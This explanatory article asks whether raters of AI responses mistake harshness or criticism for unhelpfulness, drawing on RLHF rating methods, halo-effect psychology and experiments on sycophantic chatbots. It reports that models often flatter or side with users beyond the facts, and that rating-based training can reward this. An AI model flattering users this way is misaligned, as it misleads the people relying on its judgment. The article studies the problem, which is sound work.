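# Do raters of AI responses mistake harshness for unhelpfulness?

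## What does it mean to mistake harshness for unhelpfulness?

Companies train AI chatbots partly on people's opinions of their responses. Developers first train a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to continue text. They then ask people which of its responses are good and adjust the model towards the ones those people favour. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the reliance on opinion with the example of a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, because nobody can look up which of two poems is better. A rater is anyone who scores or compares responses, whether a paid annotator, a crowdworker hired online for small tasks or a user who votes. Raters mistake harshness for unhelpfulness when they dislike a response because it seems unkind and record that dislike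 as a judgment that the response was unhelpful.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to review a plan for a meal-kit business. Each box sells for $12 but costs $7 in ingredients and $6 in courier fees, so every sale loses a dollar. Here are four possible responses.

| | Approves of the plan | Criticises the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Warm wording | "What a lovely idea. I'd feel good about launching this." | "What a lovely idea. It does lose money at the moment, because each box costs $13 and sells for $12, but charging $15 would put that right." |
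| Blunt wording | "The plan is fine. Launch it." | "This plan loses money. Each box costs $13 and sells for $12. Charge $15." |

The two rows differ in tone, which is the wording of a response apart from its content. The two columns differ in verdict, which is whether the response approves or disapproves of the user's work, belief or conduct. Substance is how accurate, complete and usable the content is, including whether the verdict is right. Both critical responses have good and nearly identical substance, since each gives the loss, its cause and a remedy. Both approving responses have poor substance, because a user who follows them will lose money.

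Harshness is the rater's impression that a response is unkind, and it can come from the tone, the verdict or both. Someone who wrote a business plan may feel stung even by the warm criticism, but few would call "Launch it" unkind, though it is as curt as anything in the table. Tone can also be something other than warm or blunt. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) has its judge sort responses by tone alone, and one category is patronising, for help that assumes the user is not very competent, which can grate even when it is friendly.

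Conflation is the change in a response's helpfulness rating caused by harshness that doesn't affect how useful the response is. For example, a rater might give the warm criticism five out of five for helpfulness and the blunt one three. If the plan's author would have corrected the price equally well after reading either, the two-point difference is conflation.

### How developers collect ratings

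In the simplest format, a rater reads one response and gives it a single score, often from 1 to 5. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, collected overall quality scores on that scale and let the raters decide which criteria mattered. Other projects ask for several scores. In the HelpSteer dataset, as *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) describes it, one annotator scored each response on five scales: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. None of these measures tone, so an annotator who found a response rude could record that only in a score meant for something else.

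Preference pairs are the more common format for training. The rater sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better one. The AI company Anthropic released an early public collection of more than 160,000 pairs. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), such a collection typically records the prompt, the two responses and a label for the preferred one, so the reason for the choice is missing. If a rater ranks a blunt criticism below another response, the label is the same whether the rater found the criticism rude or wrong.

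Developers also learn from users' votes. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT and choices between side-by-side responses, and concedes that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses. Unlike a paid annotator, a user who votes is often rating a review of their own plan.

Raters can favor one response when they score each separately and another when they compare the two directly. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had the same 33 annotators judge 720 pairs of responses both ways, at different times. An annotator's separate scores implied the same choice as that annotator's direct comparison in only 60% of cases, counting "no preference" as a choice. A penalty for bluntness found in separate scores may therefore be larger, smaller or absent in direct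 comparisons.

Whatever format the ratings take, developers usually use them to train a reward model, which is a second model that predicts how highly people would rate a response. They then adjust the chatbot to make responses with high predicted ratings more likely.

### A simple model of a rating

The definitions above fit into one line:

rating = a × substance + b × tone + c × verdict + noise

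Tone is 1 for warm wording and 0 for blunt wording, verdict is 1 for approval and 0 for criticism, and substance is a score for how good the content is. The coefficient *a* is the number of rating points added by each extra point of substance. The coefficient *b* is the number added by warm wording when substance and verdict stay the same, and *c* is the number added by approval when substance and tone stay the same. Because the substance score already includes whether the verdict is correct, *c* measures a preference for approval itself, separate from any reward for being right. Noise is whatever varies between raters or occasions.

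Suppose, as an invented example, that the critical responses have a substance of 3 and the approving ones a substance of 1, with *a* at 1, *b* at 0.5 and *c* at 1. The warm criticism then scores 3.5, the blunt criticism 3, the warm approval 2.5 and the blunt approval 2. These raters are biased, but they still score the good advice higher. If they are bad at spotting the pricing mistake, so that *a* falls to 0.5, the blunt criticism drops to 1.5 and the warm approval to 2. The response that would ruin the user now outscores the one that would save the business, though the raters' taste for warmth and approval has not changed. In general, warm approval outscores blunt criticism whenever *b* + *c* is larger than *a* times the gap in substance.

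There is some reason to think *a* can be small for accuracy. Hosking and colleagues fitted an equation of this general form, predicting overall quality scores from the errors that a separate group of raters had marked. Refusing to answer lowered the predicted score the most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

Collecting more ratings does not solve the problem. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that developers commonly treat disagreement between raters as noise around a stable preference. On that assumption, the average of many labels approaches the true preference. Averaging shrinks the noise term, but it leaves *b* and *c* unchanged if most raters share them.

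We also can't assume that *b* and *c* are positive. *HumT DumT* (2025) found that the preferred responses in preference data were, on the whole, less warm and less human-like than the rejected ones. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran an experiment in which 1,500 participants consulted a chatbot before making decisions. Some used a version instructed to be more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with, flatter or validate the user beyond what the facts support. Participants rated that version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Neither result estimates *b* or *c*, because the responses also differed in content. The more sycophantic chatbot, for example, gave noticeably more one-sided arguments. But both results are reasons not to assume that people prefer warmth and agreement.

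The equation is also simplified in that it adds the effects of tone and verdict separately. Bluntness may lower ratings only when the verdict is negative, and the equation would then need an interaction term.

### Why a harsh response might get a low rating

*Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026) studied an AI interviewer that gave people feedback on their answers. Some participants got encouragement, some got an evaluation, and some got both. The evaluation alone was informative but got the lowest usefulness ratings, and several participants called it "critical". The combination got the highest ratings. At least four explanations fit this pattern, with very different implications.

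Perhaps the tone really did make the feedback less useful, because people stop listening to a critic who irritates them. In that case the low rating is accurate. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) offer some support for this in *Polite But Boring?*. They asked 158 people to imagine making an unwise choice, such as ordering fast food against dietary advice, and then had a chatbot correct them. On seven-point scales, people who got a direct correction reported more anger than those who got a polite one (2.45 against 1.73) and found the message less persuasive (2.62 against 3.44). The two groups hardly differed in how far the message had caught their attention or made them stop and think, so people who got the direct correction seem to have listened to it and then resisted it. Because the scenarios were hypothetical, we don't know whether the direct message would have changed fewer people's choices.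 Irritation could also have affected the persuasiveness ratings themselves.

That possibility is the halo effect, the tendency for a general liking or dislike to colour judgments of separate qualities. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea to the psychologist Edward Thorndike in 1920. On this account, the rater finds the blunt response unpleasant and marks it down on everything, including helpfulness. Hosking and colleagues found a similar effect when they gave raters some responses that belonged to a different prompt, which made them irrelevant but no less true. Raters correctly marked these responses as irrelevant, but also as less factual, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. The result shows that irrelevance can trigger a halo effect in this kind of work, but it doesn't show that rudeness can.

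People may also dislike being told that they are wrong. They would then be reacting to the verdict itself, so kind wording would help only a little, and even the warm criticism of the meal-kit plan would lose points. This reaction should be strongest in users who vote on their own conversations, and weak in an annotator who has no stake in a stranger's business.

Finally, the harsh response may actually be worse. Blunt responses are often short and can leave out the reason or the remedy. In the interviewer study, the combined feedback added encouragement to everything in the evaluation, so its higher rating might reflect only the added material. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of automated essay marking, allows for this by defining halo as correlation among one rater's sub-scores beyond what the true structure of ability explains. Low marks for both manner and accuracy are not evidence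 of bias if the response was both rude and wrong.

Only the halo effect and the dislike of being told one is wrong count as conflating harshness with unhelpfulness. If readers stop listening, or if the response has worse content, a lower rating reflects a real difference in usefulness. In the equation, the dislike of being told one is wrong belongs to *c*, and worse content belongs to *a* × substance. The coefficient *b* combines the halo effect with the real loss when readers stop listening, so even a perfect estimate of *b* would not show how much conflation there is.

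### What a convincing test needs

A test has to hold content constant while varying tone. Otherwise, the gap between warm and blunt ratings equals *b* plus *a* times any difference in substance. Holding content constant is hard because telling a model to change its tone tends to change the content too. When Hosking and colleagues told models to respond in a cautious and uncertain way, the share of refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. In the experiment by Cox and colleagues, some of the polite messages gave a reason for the advice (a meal with vegetables "could be a healthier option for you"), while the direct ones just gave an order. If a test uses only a flawed plan, approval is always wrong, so the experimenter can't separate the effect of the verdict from that of substance. The test also needs a sound plan, such as the same meal kits at $15, for which approval is correct.

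A rater who prefers warm criticism to blunt criticism is not making an error, because kindness is a good reason to prefer something. It is an error only if the rater was asked about usefulness, so the rating question should ask about that alone. *Touch Your Heart* (2018), an early experiment on customer-service chatbots, defined helpfulness as useful and concrete advice and asked about it separately from empathy and appropriateness. It concluded that tone did not affect helpfulness, but it tested only empathetic, passionate and neutral tones, not harsh ones. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, also had raters score helpfulness and desirability separately.

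Even a well-worded question cannot separate the halo effect from readers who stop listening. That requires a measure of usefulness that does not depend on the rater's opinion. *The RealHumanEval* (2024) timed programmers and counted the tasks they finished with an AI assistant. The programmers' preferences matched how helpful they said the assistant was, but not necessarily how well they had done. Where performance is hard to measure, experts can check the responses for errors instead, as Hosking and colleagues did. Raters had marked more factual errors in the hesitant responses than in ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer.

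The closest model for criticism comes from teacher training. In *AI, Expert or Peer?*, Jacobsen, Mertens and colleagues (2025) gave each of 273 trainee teachers one of 30 feedback messages on a faulty learning goal, asked them to rate it, and then had them revise the goal. A more positive tone was associated with higher ratings for usefulness but had no clear link to how many of the suggestions the trainees adopted. The quality of the instruction was associated with both. Raters who mistook harshness for unhelpfulness would produce this pattern, but the messages also differed in content and the analysis is correlational. Trainees were also told to implement the suggestions, so anyone inclined to ignore an unpleasant message had little opportunity to do so.

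## How do people judge criticism from other people?

Psychologists' experiments on reactions to critics have had mixed results. In some, people who disliked someone thought worse of everything about them. In others, people disliked a negative critic but considered the critic more intelligent.

### Dislike can spread to other judgments

Evidence for the halo effect first came from workplace ratings. Thorndike (1920), in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*, discussed a 1915 study in which raters scored employees of two large industrial corporations on intelligence, industry, technical skill, reliability and other traits. Men who scored high on one trait usually scored high on the rest, and the correlations between traits were all about equally strong. If the raters had judged each trait separately, similar traits such as industry and reliability should have correlated more strongly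 than dissimilar ones. Thorndike concluded that the raters had probably thought of each man as generally good or generally inferior and let that feeling influence every score.

Correlations between ratings can't prove that liking a person changes how we judge their other qualities, because good qualities may really occur together. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) raised this objection in *The Halo Effect* and designed an experiment to avoid the problem. They filmed two seven-minute interviews with the same Belgian instructor, who spoke English with a noticeable accent. He answered the same questions warmly in one and coldly in the other. Each of 118 students watched one version. On an eight-point scale, students' average liking for him was 5.48 when he was warm and 3.18 when he was cold. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the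 cold version found them irritating. About half of the first group liked his accent, but an overwhelming majority of the second group found it irritating.

He may have smiled more when he was being warm, so the researchers showed the films without sound to 34 other students. Their ratings of his appearance and mannerisms barely differed between versions. The silent films couldn't show whether his accent was softer in the warm interview, so the result for his accent is less secure.

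The students seemed unaware of the effect. When the researchers asked 34 of them whether liking or disliking the instructor had influenced their other ratings, most said it had not. They asked another 56 whether his appearance, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold version said, on balance, that these features had made them like him less, when disliking him had probably made them rate the features lower. A rater of AI responses could therefore sincerely claim to have ignored tone even though it affected their ratings.

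However, the experiment varied more than tone. The cold instructor also said he gave weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading, which is a reason to dislike his teaching. And there is no correct answer to whether an accent is appealing, so it's hard to say the students made a mistake.

An earlier experiment by Landy and Sigall (1974) is closer to rating text, since 60 male undergraduates each evaluated an essay (Simply Psychology, *Halo Effect*). Nisbett and Wilson report that the students rated the essay higher when they believed an attractive woman had written it than when they believed an unattractive woman had. The difference was especially large when the essay was poor. If dislike of a rude writer works the same way, bluntness should lower the ratings of weak responses more than those of strong ones.

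### Harsh criticism makes people angry

Baron (1988), in *Negative effects of destructive criticism*, gave 83 undergraduates either constructive or destructive feedback on their own work. The constructive feedback was specific and considerate, and it did not blame the student's character or ability. The destructive feedback was vague and inconsiderate, and it did blame them. Krings, Jacobshagen and colleagues (2015), in *Subtly offending feedback*, quote some of its wording: "I wasn't impressed at all. The whole thing needs to be fixed." Students who received destructive criticism reported more anger and tension, and said they would be more likely to resist the critic in future disagreements. In a second experiment with 106 undergraduates, destructive criticism led people to set lower goals on later tasks and feel less capable of doing them than constructive criticism or no feedback did.

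Baron's comparison changed the substance of the criticism as well as its tone. "The whole thing needs to be fixed" is rude, but it is also bad advice because it doesn't tell the student what to fix. We therefore can't attribute all of the results to rude wording.

Krings and colleagues describe two later experiments that tested harsh wording and personal blame separately. Raver and colleagues (2012) used harsh wording without openly blaming the person's character or ability. They asked people to imagine that a colleague had called their presentation ineffective and its analysis careless. Participants reported anger and trusted the critic less. Hareli and Hess (2008) tested blame without harsh wording. Participants felt hurt when they learned that someone had blamed their failure on their lasting flaws.

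Paid annotators usually read responses to somebody else, so the reactions of bystanders matter too. Krings and colleagues had 132 students in Switzerland listen to a professor criticising another student's course paper. After each part, the listeners rated the feedback from 1 to 5 on twelve adjectives, including fair, informative and condescending, with negative adjectives reverse-scored. Constructive criticism averaged 3.93 and destructive criticism 2.37. Criticism that exaggerated or dwelt on small mistakes, such as treating misplaced full stops in the references as a failure to meet a fundamental requirement of scientific work, averaged 3.02. The professor kept a friendly manner throughout. Bystanders can evidently find criticism offensive even when the speaker sounds kind, though nearly all these bystanders identified at least moderately with the student.

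Listeners who found feedback more pleasant and respectful also tended to find it more informative and instructive, and a statistical analysis grouped all twelve adjectives into a single factor. A halo effect would produce this pattern, but the destructive feedback may really have been less instructive. One destructive example told the student only that they had not understood how to organise an empirical paper, while a constructive example recommended adding theories that explained the general mechanisms.

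Rudeness and poor content probably go together in ordinary life as well. *When Feedback Crosses the Line* (Zhao, Dunkailo and colleagues, 2026), which draws on research with 402 full-time employees in the United States, lists judgment without guidance as a feature of destructive criticism, along with character attacks and public shaming. People who have received a lot of this kind of criticism have some reason to expect a rude response to be unhelpful. That expectation misleads them when a blunt response gives good guidance.

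### Negative critics can seem more intelligent

The psychologist Teresa Amabile found nearly the opposite of a halo effect. *Brilliant but Cruel* (Amabile, 1983) reports two studies that used excerpts from real book reviews and versions edited to change how favourable they were but not their content. According to The Dish (2014), she showed 55 students edited excerpts from two *New York Times* reviews by the same writer, without naming the writer. The students thought the negative reviewer was more intelligent and competent, but also less warm and more cruel. In *Brilliant but Cruel*, negative reviewers seemed more expert even when independent judges thought the positive review had better and more forceful content.

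The students' dislike of the critic did not lower their opinion of the critic's ability. One possible reason is that people treat warmth and competence as a trade-off, so someone who seems cold also seems more competent. Kervyn, Judd and Yzerbyt (2009) call this pattern the compensation effect in *You want to appear competent?*. Amabile's result is not direct evidence about helpfulness, because a reader can think a reviewer brilliant and get nothing useful from the review. Her edits also changed the verdict, so they do not show that a blunt critic seems smarter than a polite critic who reaches the same conclusion.

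Later research on shoppers instead found that people consider negative reviewers less credible than positive ones. *Are Critics More Credible?* (Kim and Goodman, 2023), a working paper with twelve studies, asked people to rate reviewers' credibility, meaning their expertise and trustworthiness. In the first study, 347 undergraduates rated the writer of a one-star blender review 3.60 on average and the writer of a five-star review 4.31. Negative reviewers got lower ratings in nearly all the studies, including one in which some reviewers had credentials.

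Kim and Goodman's explanation is that shoppers expect praise. On the review site Yelp, for example, 68% of reviews give four or five stars, so a negative reviewer looks out of step. To test this, they changed what readers expected, first by lowering expectations for a vacuum cleaner and then by choosing products and services with good or bad reputations. The average credibility scores were:

| What people were reading about | Negative reviewer | Positive reviewer |
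|---|---|---|
| Vacuum cleaner, usual expectations | 3.60 | 4.41 |
| Vacuum cleaner, low expectations | 4.22 | 4.07 |
| Batteries and chocolates | 3.94 | 4.61 |
| Public parking and the vehicle licensing office | 4.21 | 4.24 |

The penalty disappeared when readers did not expect praise, but negative reviewers did not gain a clear advantage either. Expectations might help explain why these results differ from Amabile's, since readers of a newspaper's book pages expect critics to find fault. None of these studies tested that explanation directly, and the two lines of research also differed in their products and questions.

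A reviewer's manner can affect how readers respond, whether the review is positive or negative. Steinmetz and Pronin (2025), in *The objectivity illusion and perceptions of online reviews*, studied reviewers who tend to regard their own opinions as objective. Readers found those reviewers less likeable and their reviews less persuasive, for both positive and negative reviews. This fits the dislike explanation better than the competence one.

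### Criticism can help people who don't find it useful

*Moderators of employee reactions to negative feedback* (Steelman and Rutkowski, 2004) summarises earlier research as showing that people do not see unfavourable feedback as useful, even when its only purpose is to help them develop. Yet such feedback can improve their work. In the experiment reported in *Effects of feedback sign and credibility on goal setting and task performance*, people who received negative feedback later performed better than people who received positive feedback. Negative feedback also led to higher goals and better performance when it was more credible.

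However, feedback does not always help. A meta-analysis by Kluger and DeNisi (1996) combined 607 estimates of its effect on performance, covering 23,663 observations. Feedback raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, a moderate gain, but more than a third of the estimates showed a decline. Whether the feedback was positive or negative did not explain the difference. Kluger and DeNisi proposed that feedback works less well when it draws attention away from the task and towards the self. On this theory, a harsh remark about the person can hurt performance. "You obviously can't do basic arithmetic" would make the meal-kit owner think about being stupid, while "Each box costs $13 and sells for $12" would keep the owner thinking about prices.

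Research on "wise feedback" tested whether a critic can prevent that damage without weakening the criticism. In *The Mentor's Dilemma*, Cohen, Steele and Ross (1999) gave Black and white university students critical feedback on their writing. Among students who received only criticism, Black students saw the critic as more biased and felt less motivated than white students did. The gap closed when the critic also said that the standards were high and that the student could meet them. Adding general praise worked less well. A rater who rewards compliments of any kind may therefore be rewarding a less effective form of warmth.

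Yeager and colleagues (2014) tested the idea in schools. In their first experiment, teachers commented on essays by 44 seventh-grade pupils, and the researchers attached one of two notes to each essay. One note said that the teacher had high expectations and knew the pupil could meet them. The other said only that the comments were meant as feedback. Among Black pupils, 17% revised their essays after receiving the neutral note, compared with about 70% after the encouraging note. The difference was smaller among white pupils. The size of the effect is very uncertain because the sample was so small, but the design is unusually relevant because the encouraging note changed how pupils received the comments without changing the comments themselves. The result suggests that some of the extra points raters give to considerate criticism may reflect a real gain in usefulness.

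### When harshness should lower a rating, and when it might raise one

If dislike drives helpfulness ratings, blunt criticism should score lower than warm criticism with the same content, but if raters read bluntness as a sign of competence, it should score at least as high. Dislike is likely to have the larger effect when the criticism concerns the rater's own work, as it did for Baron's students. Dislike should also be stronger when the response attacks the person, and when the rater is used to praise, as Yelp readers are and as someone who has just read twenty flattering chatbot responses would be.

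The competence effect is most likely when the rater has no stake in the work, expects to see faults and can check the reasons given. It may also depend on what the rater is asked. The students in Amabile's study answered questions about the reviewer's intelligence, so the closest equivalent for an AI response is a score for correctness or expertise. Bluntness could raise that score and still lower the response's score for helpfulness.

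Amabile varied the verdict, while Raver and colleagues studied harsh wording, so both effects could occur in the same rating. A rater might respect a response for finding the flaw in the meal-kit plan but dislike it for being curt.

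## Is it the wording or the verdict that lowers a rating?

An experiment has to vary both the wording of a criticism and the criticism itself to show which one raters react to. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, varied both in a chatbot's advice on personal conflicts. People rated advice higher when it approved of their behaviour. Warm wording made no statistically significant difference, but the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect and did not test harsh wording.

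### Four responses to the same conflict

The conflicts came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose four posts in which the top comment blamed the writer but GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had sided with the writer. In one, the writer announces a pregnancy to relatives at Christmas, three weeks after a sister-in-law's miscarriage. In another, the writer gives a cousin's teenage daughter a Cartier ring and a designer handbag, and the girl's mother is furious at being outspent.

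In the preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues report that they used GPT-4o's original reply as the neutral approval. They had GPT-4o rewrite it to blame the user, with the Reddit comment's arguments but in the original reply's style. They then had GPT-4o reword both versions in the voice of a close friend while keeping the content the same. Each post therefore had a neutral approval, a neutral criticism, a warm approval and a warm criticism, for 16 texts in all. The researchers call the approving responses sycophantic because they contradicted the forum's verdict.

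In study 2a, each of 804 people read one post, imagined being its writer, and read one of the four responses. They described how they might feel, wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, and then rated the response's quality from 1 to 7. The question was about quality in general, so a participant who values kindness could reasonably factor it into the rating.

### Approval raised ratings more than warmth did

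The neutral criticism scored about 4.8 for quality. The estimates in the preprint imply that the other responses scored higher by these amounts:

| | Warm criticism | Neutral approval | Warm approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Trust in its ability | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Trust in its morals | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.39 |

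With neutral wording, approval added 0.64 points to the quality rating (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.97). Warm wording added 0.26 points to the rating of the criticism, but the interval (−0.07 to 0.59) includes zero, so the difference could be due to chance. Wording had no significant effect on rated quality after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes, which is likely to produce a few false positives.

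The lack of a significant effect is weak evidence that warm wording doesn't affect ratings. The top of the interval for warm wording, 0.59, is nearly as large as the estimated effect of approval. Study 2a had about 200 people per group. Given how much individual ratings varied, it would have needed almost 700 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.26.

The 0.64 difference also applies only to the neutral responses. Among the warm ones, approval scored 0.22 points above criticism, because warmth raised the rating of criticism by 0.26 and lowered the rating of approval by 0.16. This interaction could be chance too, since its interval, −0.90 to 0.05, includes zero. The pattern was stronger for moral trust, the belief that the chatbot is honest and well-meaning. On that measure, warm criticism did as well as warm approval, and Cheng and colleagues report that the interaction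 was still significant after correction. The published article and the preprint give slightly different sizes for it, −0.57 and −0.63.

If the pattern is real, the equation for a rating does need an interaction term, because *b* would be positive for criticism and slightly negative for approval. Someone who has just been blamed would understandably appreciate some warmth. The reason warmth would lower the ratings of approving responses is less clear, but a chatbot that takes your side while posing as your close friend may seem insincere.

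### The warm criticism was also a milder criticism

GPT-4o was supposed to change only the style when it made the warm versions, but it also changed the content of the responses to the pregnancy post, which Cheng and colleagues print in the preprint. The neutral criticism says, "Your actions were poorly thought out," and adds that such insensitivity probably explains why the sister-in-law doesn't feel close to the user's family. The warm criticism leaves out both remarks. It says that the timing "might have felt a bit insensitive" and that the user probably didn't mean to upset anyone. It ends by expressing confidence that the user will do better next time.

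So only the neutral criticism of this post contained a personal attack. The attack also seems to rest on a misreading, because the post describes the sister-in-law as distant from her own family. A reader who noticed this would have had good reason to score the neutral criticism lower. For this post at least, the 0.26 points may reflect milder and more accurate criticism as well as a warmer tone. The confidence in the user also resembles the assurance that made critical feedback more effective in research on wise feedback.

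The measured effect of approval, 0.64 points, has a similar problem. The forum judged the user to be in the wrong in all four disputes, so by its judgment the approving response always gave the wrong verdict. If the forum was right, people preferred approval even though its substance was worse, and their taste for approval must add more than 0.64 points. The measured effect equals *c* minus *a* times the gap in substance, so *c* is larger than the measured effect whenever *a* and the gap are positive.

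But the forum may have been wrong about some of these disputes. The only offence in the handbag dispute was a generous gift, and the researchers treated the top comment as the community's view. Readers who thought the gift was fine would have rated the approving response higher because they thought it was correct. The study had no cases in which approval was clearly correct, just as a test that used only a flawed business plan would have none.

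### The same words scored higher when people thought a human wrote them

Study 2b repeated the experiment with 801 new participants and only the neutral texts. This time the researchers told some participants that the response came from an AI system and others that it came from a person. Approval raised the quality rating by 0.90 points (interval 0.56 to 1.25). That is higher than the 0.64 from study 2a, but the intervals overlap, so the results are consistent.

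A label naming a human raised the quality rating by 0.64 points and moral trust by 1.09 points. Both groups read exactly the same words, so the content can't explain the difference. Comparisons of tone can't be this clean, because changing the tone means changing the words.

The label had no significant effect on how people judged their own behaviour or on whether they meant to repair the relationship. People who thought they were reading AI advice rated it lower in quality but seem to have been influenced by it just as much. People can therefore mark down advice for a reason, in this case AI authorship, that makes little difference to what they do with it. Raters who mistake harshness for unhelpfulness would show the same pattern with harsh advice, but the result does not establish that harshness has this effect.

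### People apologised more after the advice they rated lower

The researchers also asked participants whether they should apologise, do something to improve the situation or change their own behaviour, and combined the answers into a score from 1 to 7. People who had read criticism scored 1.34 points higher than those who had read approval in study 2a, and 1.04 points higher in study 2b. They also thought themselves less in the right, by 2.07 and 1.55 points. In the messages to the other person, 75% of them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approval.

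If the users were at fault, criticism was the more useful response, yet people still rated it lower in quality. This fits the idea that people mark down advice for saying they are wrong. But the argument assumes that an apology was due, and it isn't clear that apologising for a generous present helps the person who gave it. The researchers also measured intentions a few minutes after the advice, in an imagined dispute, so we don't know whether anyone would have reconciled with a real sister-in-law.

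Warm wording had no clear effect on participants' willingness to make amends (0.12 points, interval −0.18 to 0.43) or their view of their own behaviour (0.15 points, interval −0.16 to 0.47). So there is no sign that they stopped listening to the neutral criticism, even with its jab about the sister-in-law. The evidence from Cox, Wester and van Berkel that directness makes a correction less persuasive came only from people's own opinions. If warmth adds a quarter of a point to a criticism's rating without making people any readier to act on it, most of that quarter-point comes from raters mistaking harshness for unhelpfulness, but the estimates are too imprecise to say so with confidence.

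### A polite chatbot also lost points for disapproving

Study 3 replaced the imagined disputes with real ones. Each of 800 participants recalled a conflict of their own that resembled one of four examples, such as leaving a sibling out of a small party, and discussed it for eight turns with one of two chatbots built from GPT-4o. The researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

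People rated the approving chatbot's responses 0.46 points higher for quality (interval 0.27 to 0.66). They also rated their trust in its ability 0.43 points higher, their trust in its morals 0.45 points higher, and their likelihood of using it again 0.61 points higher. They felt 1.03 points more in the right about the conflict and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship.

Both chatbots had instructions to stay polite, respectful and empathic, so rude wording is unlikely to explain the critical chatbot's lower ratings. Of the three studies, this one gives the strongest reason to think that people rate disapproval lower even when it is polite.

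It is much weaker evidence that they are mistaken to do so. The critical chatbot's verdict was fixed before the user typed anything. The researchers chose ambiguous, low-stakes situations in which either person might have a case, so in many conversations the disapproval was probably excessive. They also told both chatbots not to suggest any action unless the user asked about it. This matters little when the chatbot says the user did nothing wrong, but it makes criticism much less useful. Someone who is told that leaving a brother off the guest list was morally unacceptable, and gets no advice about what to do now, has good reason to give the response a low score.

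The effect in study 3 was smaller than in the imagined disputes, even though people should dislike criticism more when it concerns their own behaviour. This may be partly because both live chatbots were polite. The fairer comparison is with the warm responses in study 2a, where approval added only 0.22 points. The effect in real conflicts was larger than that, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to show whether people dislike criticism more when it is about them.

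A better test would vary the verdict and the content separately. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes a series of experiments on political conversations, and one came close to this design. Some participants talked to a chatbot that agreed with them and others to one that disagreed. Within each group, some chatbots supplied facts about the topic while others only validated or disagreed. The headline finding was about participants' opinions of themselves. With a question about helpfulness added, the same design would show whether people still rate disagreement lower when it comes with evidence.

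### Did approval gain points, or did criticism lose them?

Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval but not with a neutral response, so the 0.64-point difference could be a bonus for approval, a penalty for criticism or some of each. They tried writing neutral responses, but participants often took them as approval, apparently because people who describe a dispute and hear no objection assume they were judged to be in the right.

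An experiment by Hall and Hart, published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026, included a third chatbot that might fill the gap. According to Lee's Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026; roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees with them"), 438 participants each picked a relationship problem they cared about and discussed it with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or a popular model with no special instructions. Participants liked the validating chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. The default chatbot had much the same effect as the validating one.

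This could mean that challenging people lowers a chatbot's ratings while validating them doesn't raise them, or that Hall and Hart's default chatbot resembled the validating one because it was validating people too. Default chatbots are a poor stand-in for neutral ones. When Cheng and colleagues gave general requests for advice to 11 leading models, the models approved of the user's behaviour in an average of 87% of the responses that took a clear position, compared with 39% for human advisers. On 2,000 forum posts in which the community had blamed the writer, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. The researchers also gave the conversations from study 3 to GPT-4o and GPT-5 without the special instructions, and both approved of users about as often as the chatbot that had been told to.

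The choice of comparison may also explain a conflict with earlier evidence. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found a more sycophantic chatbot less useful than the ordinary version. The ordinary version was probably already quite agreeable, so the experiment tested whether people want extra flattery, whereas Cheng and colleagues tested whether people prefer approval to blame. Someone can easily want neither flattery nor blame. The tasks also differed, since Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had decisions to make and some reason to want both sides of the argument.

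For training, the relevant comparison is with the response a model would ordinarily give. If models already approve of most users, a rater who sees a critical response is usually comparing it with an approving one.

### People can learn from a chatbot they like less

Participants in Hall and Hart's experiment preferred the validating chatbot in some ways, but Lee reports that those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth, which the researchers took as a sign of greater mental effort.

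A strong halo effect should have lowered the scores for learning along with those for enjoyment, but any drop was too small to reverse the result. Amabile's students likewise disliked the negative book reviewer but thought the reviewer more intelligent. In both cases people answered a fairly specific question, while Cheng and colleagues asked about quality in general, which leaves more room for a reader's feelings to affect the answer. A rater who gives blunt advice a low mark for quality might still admit to learning something from it.

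There are other explanations. A chatbot that challenges people has to bring up considerations they hadn't mentioned, so participants may really have learned more from it, enough to outweigh some halo effect. The longer messages could also come from people defending themselves. The experiment measured whether participants felt they had learned something, but not whether they made better decisions. Lee gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to say how much liking and learning differed.

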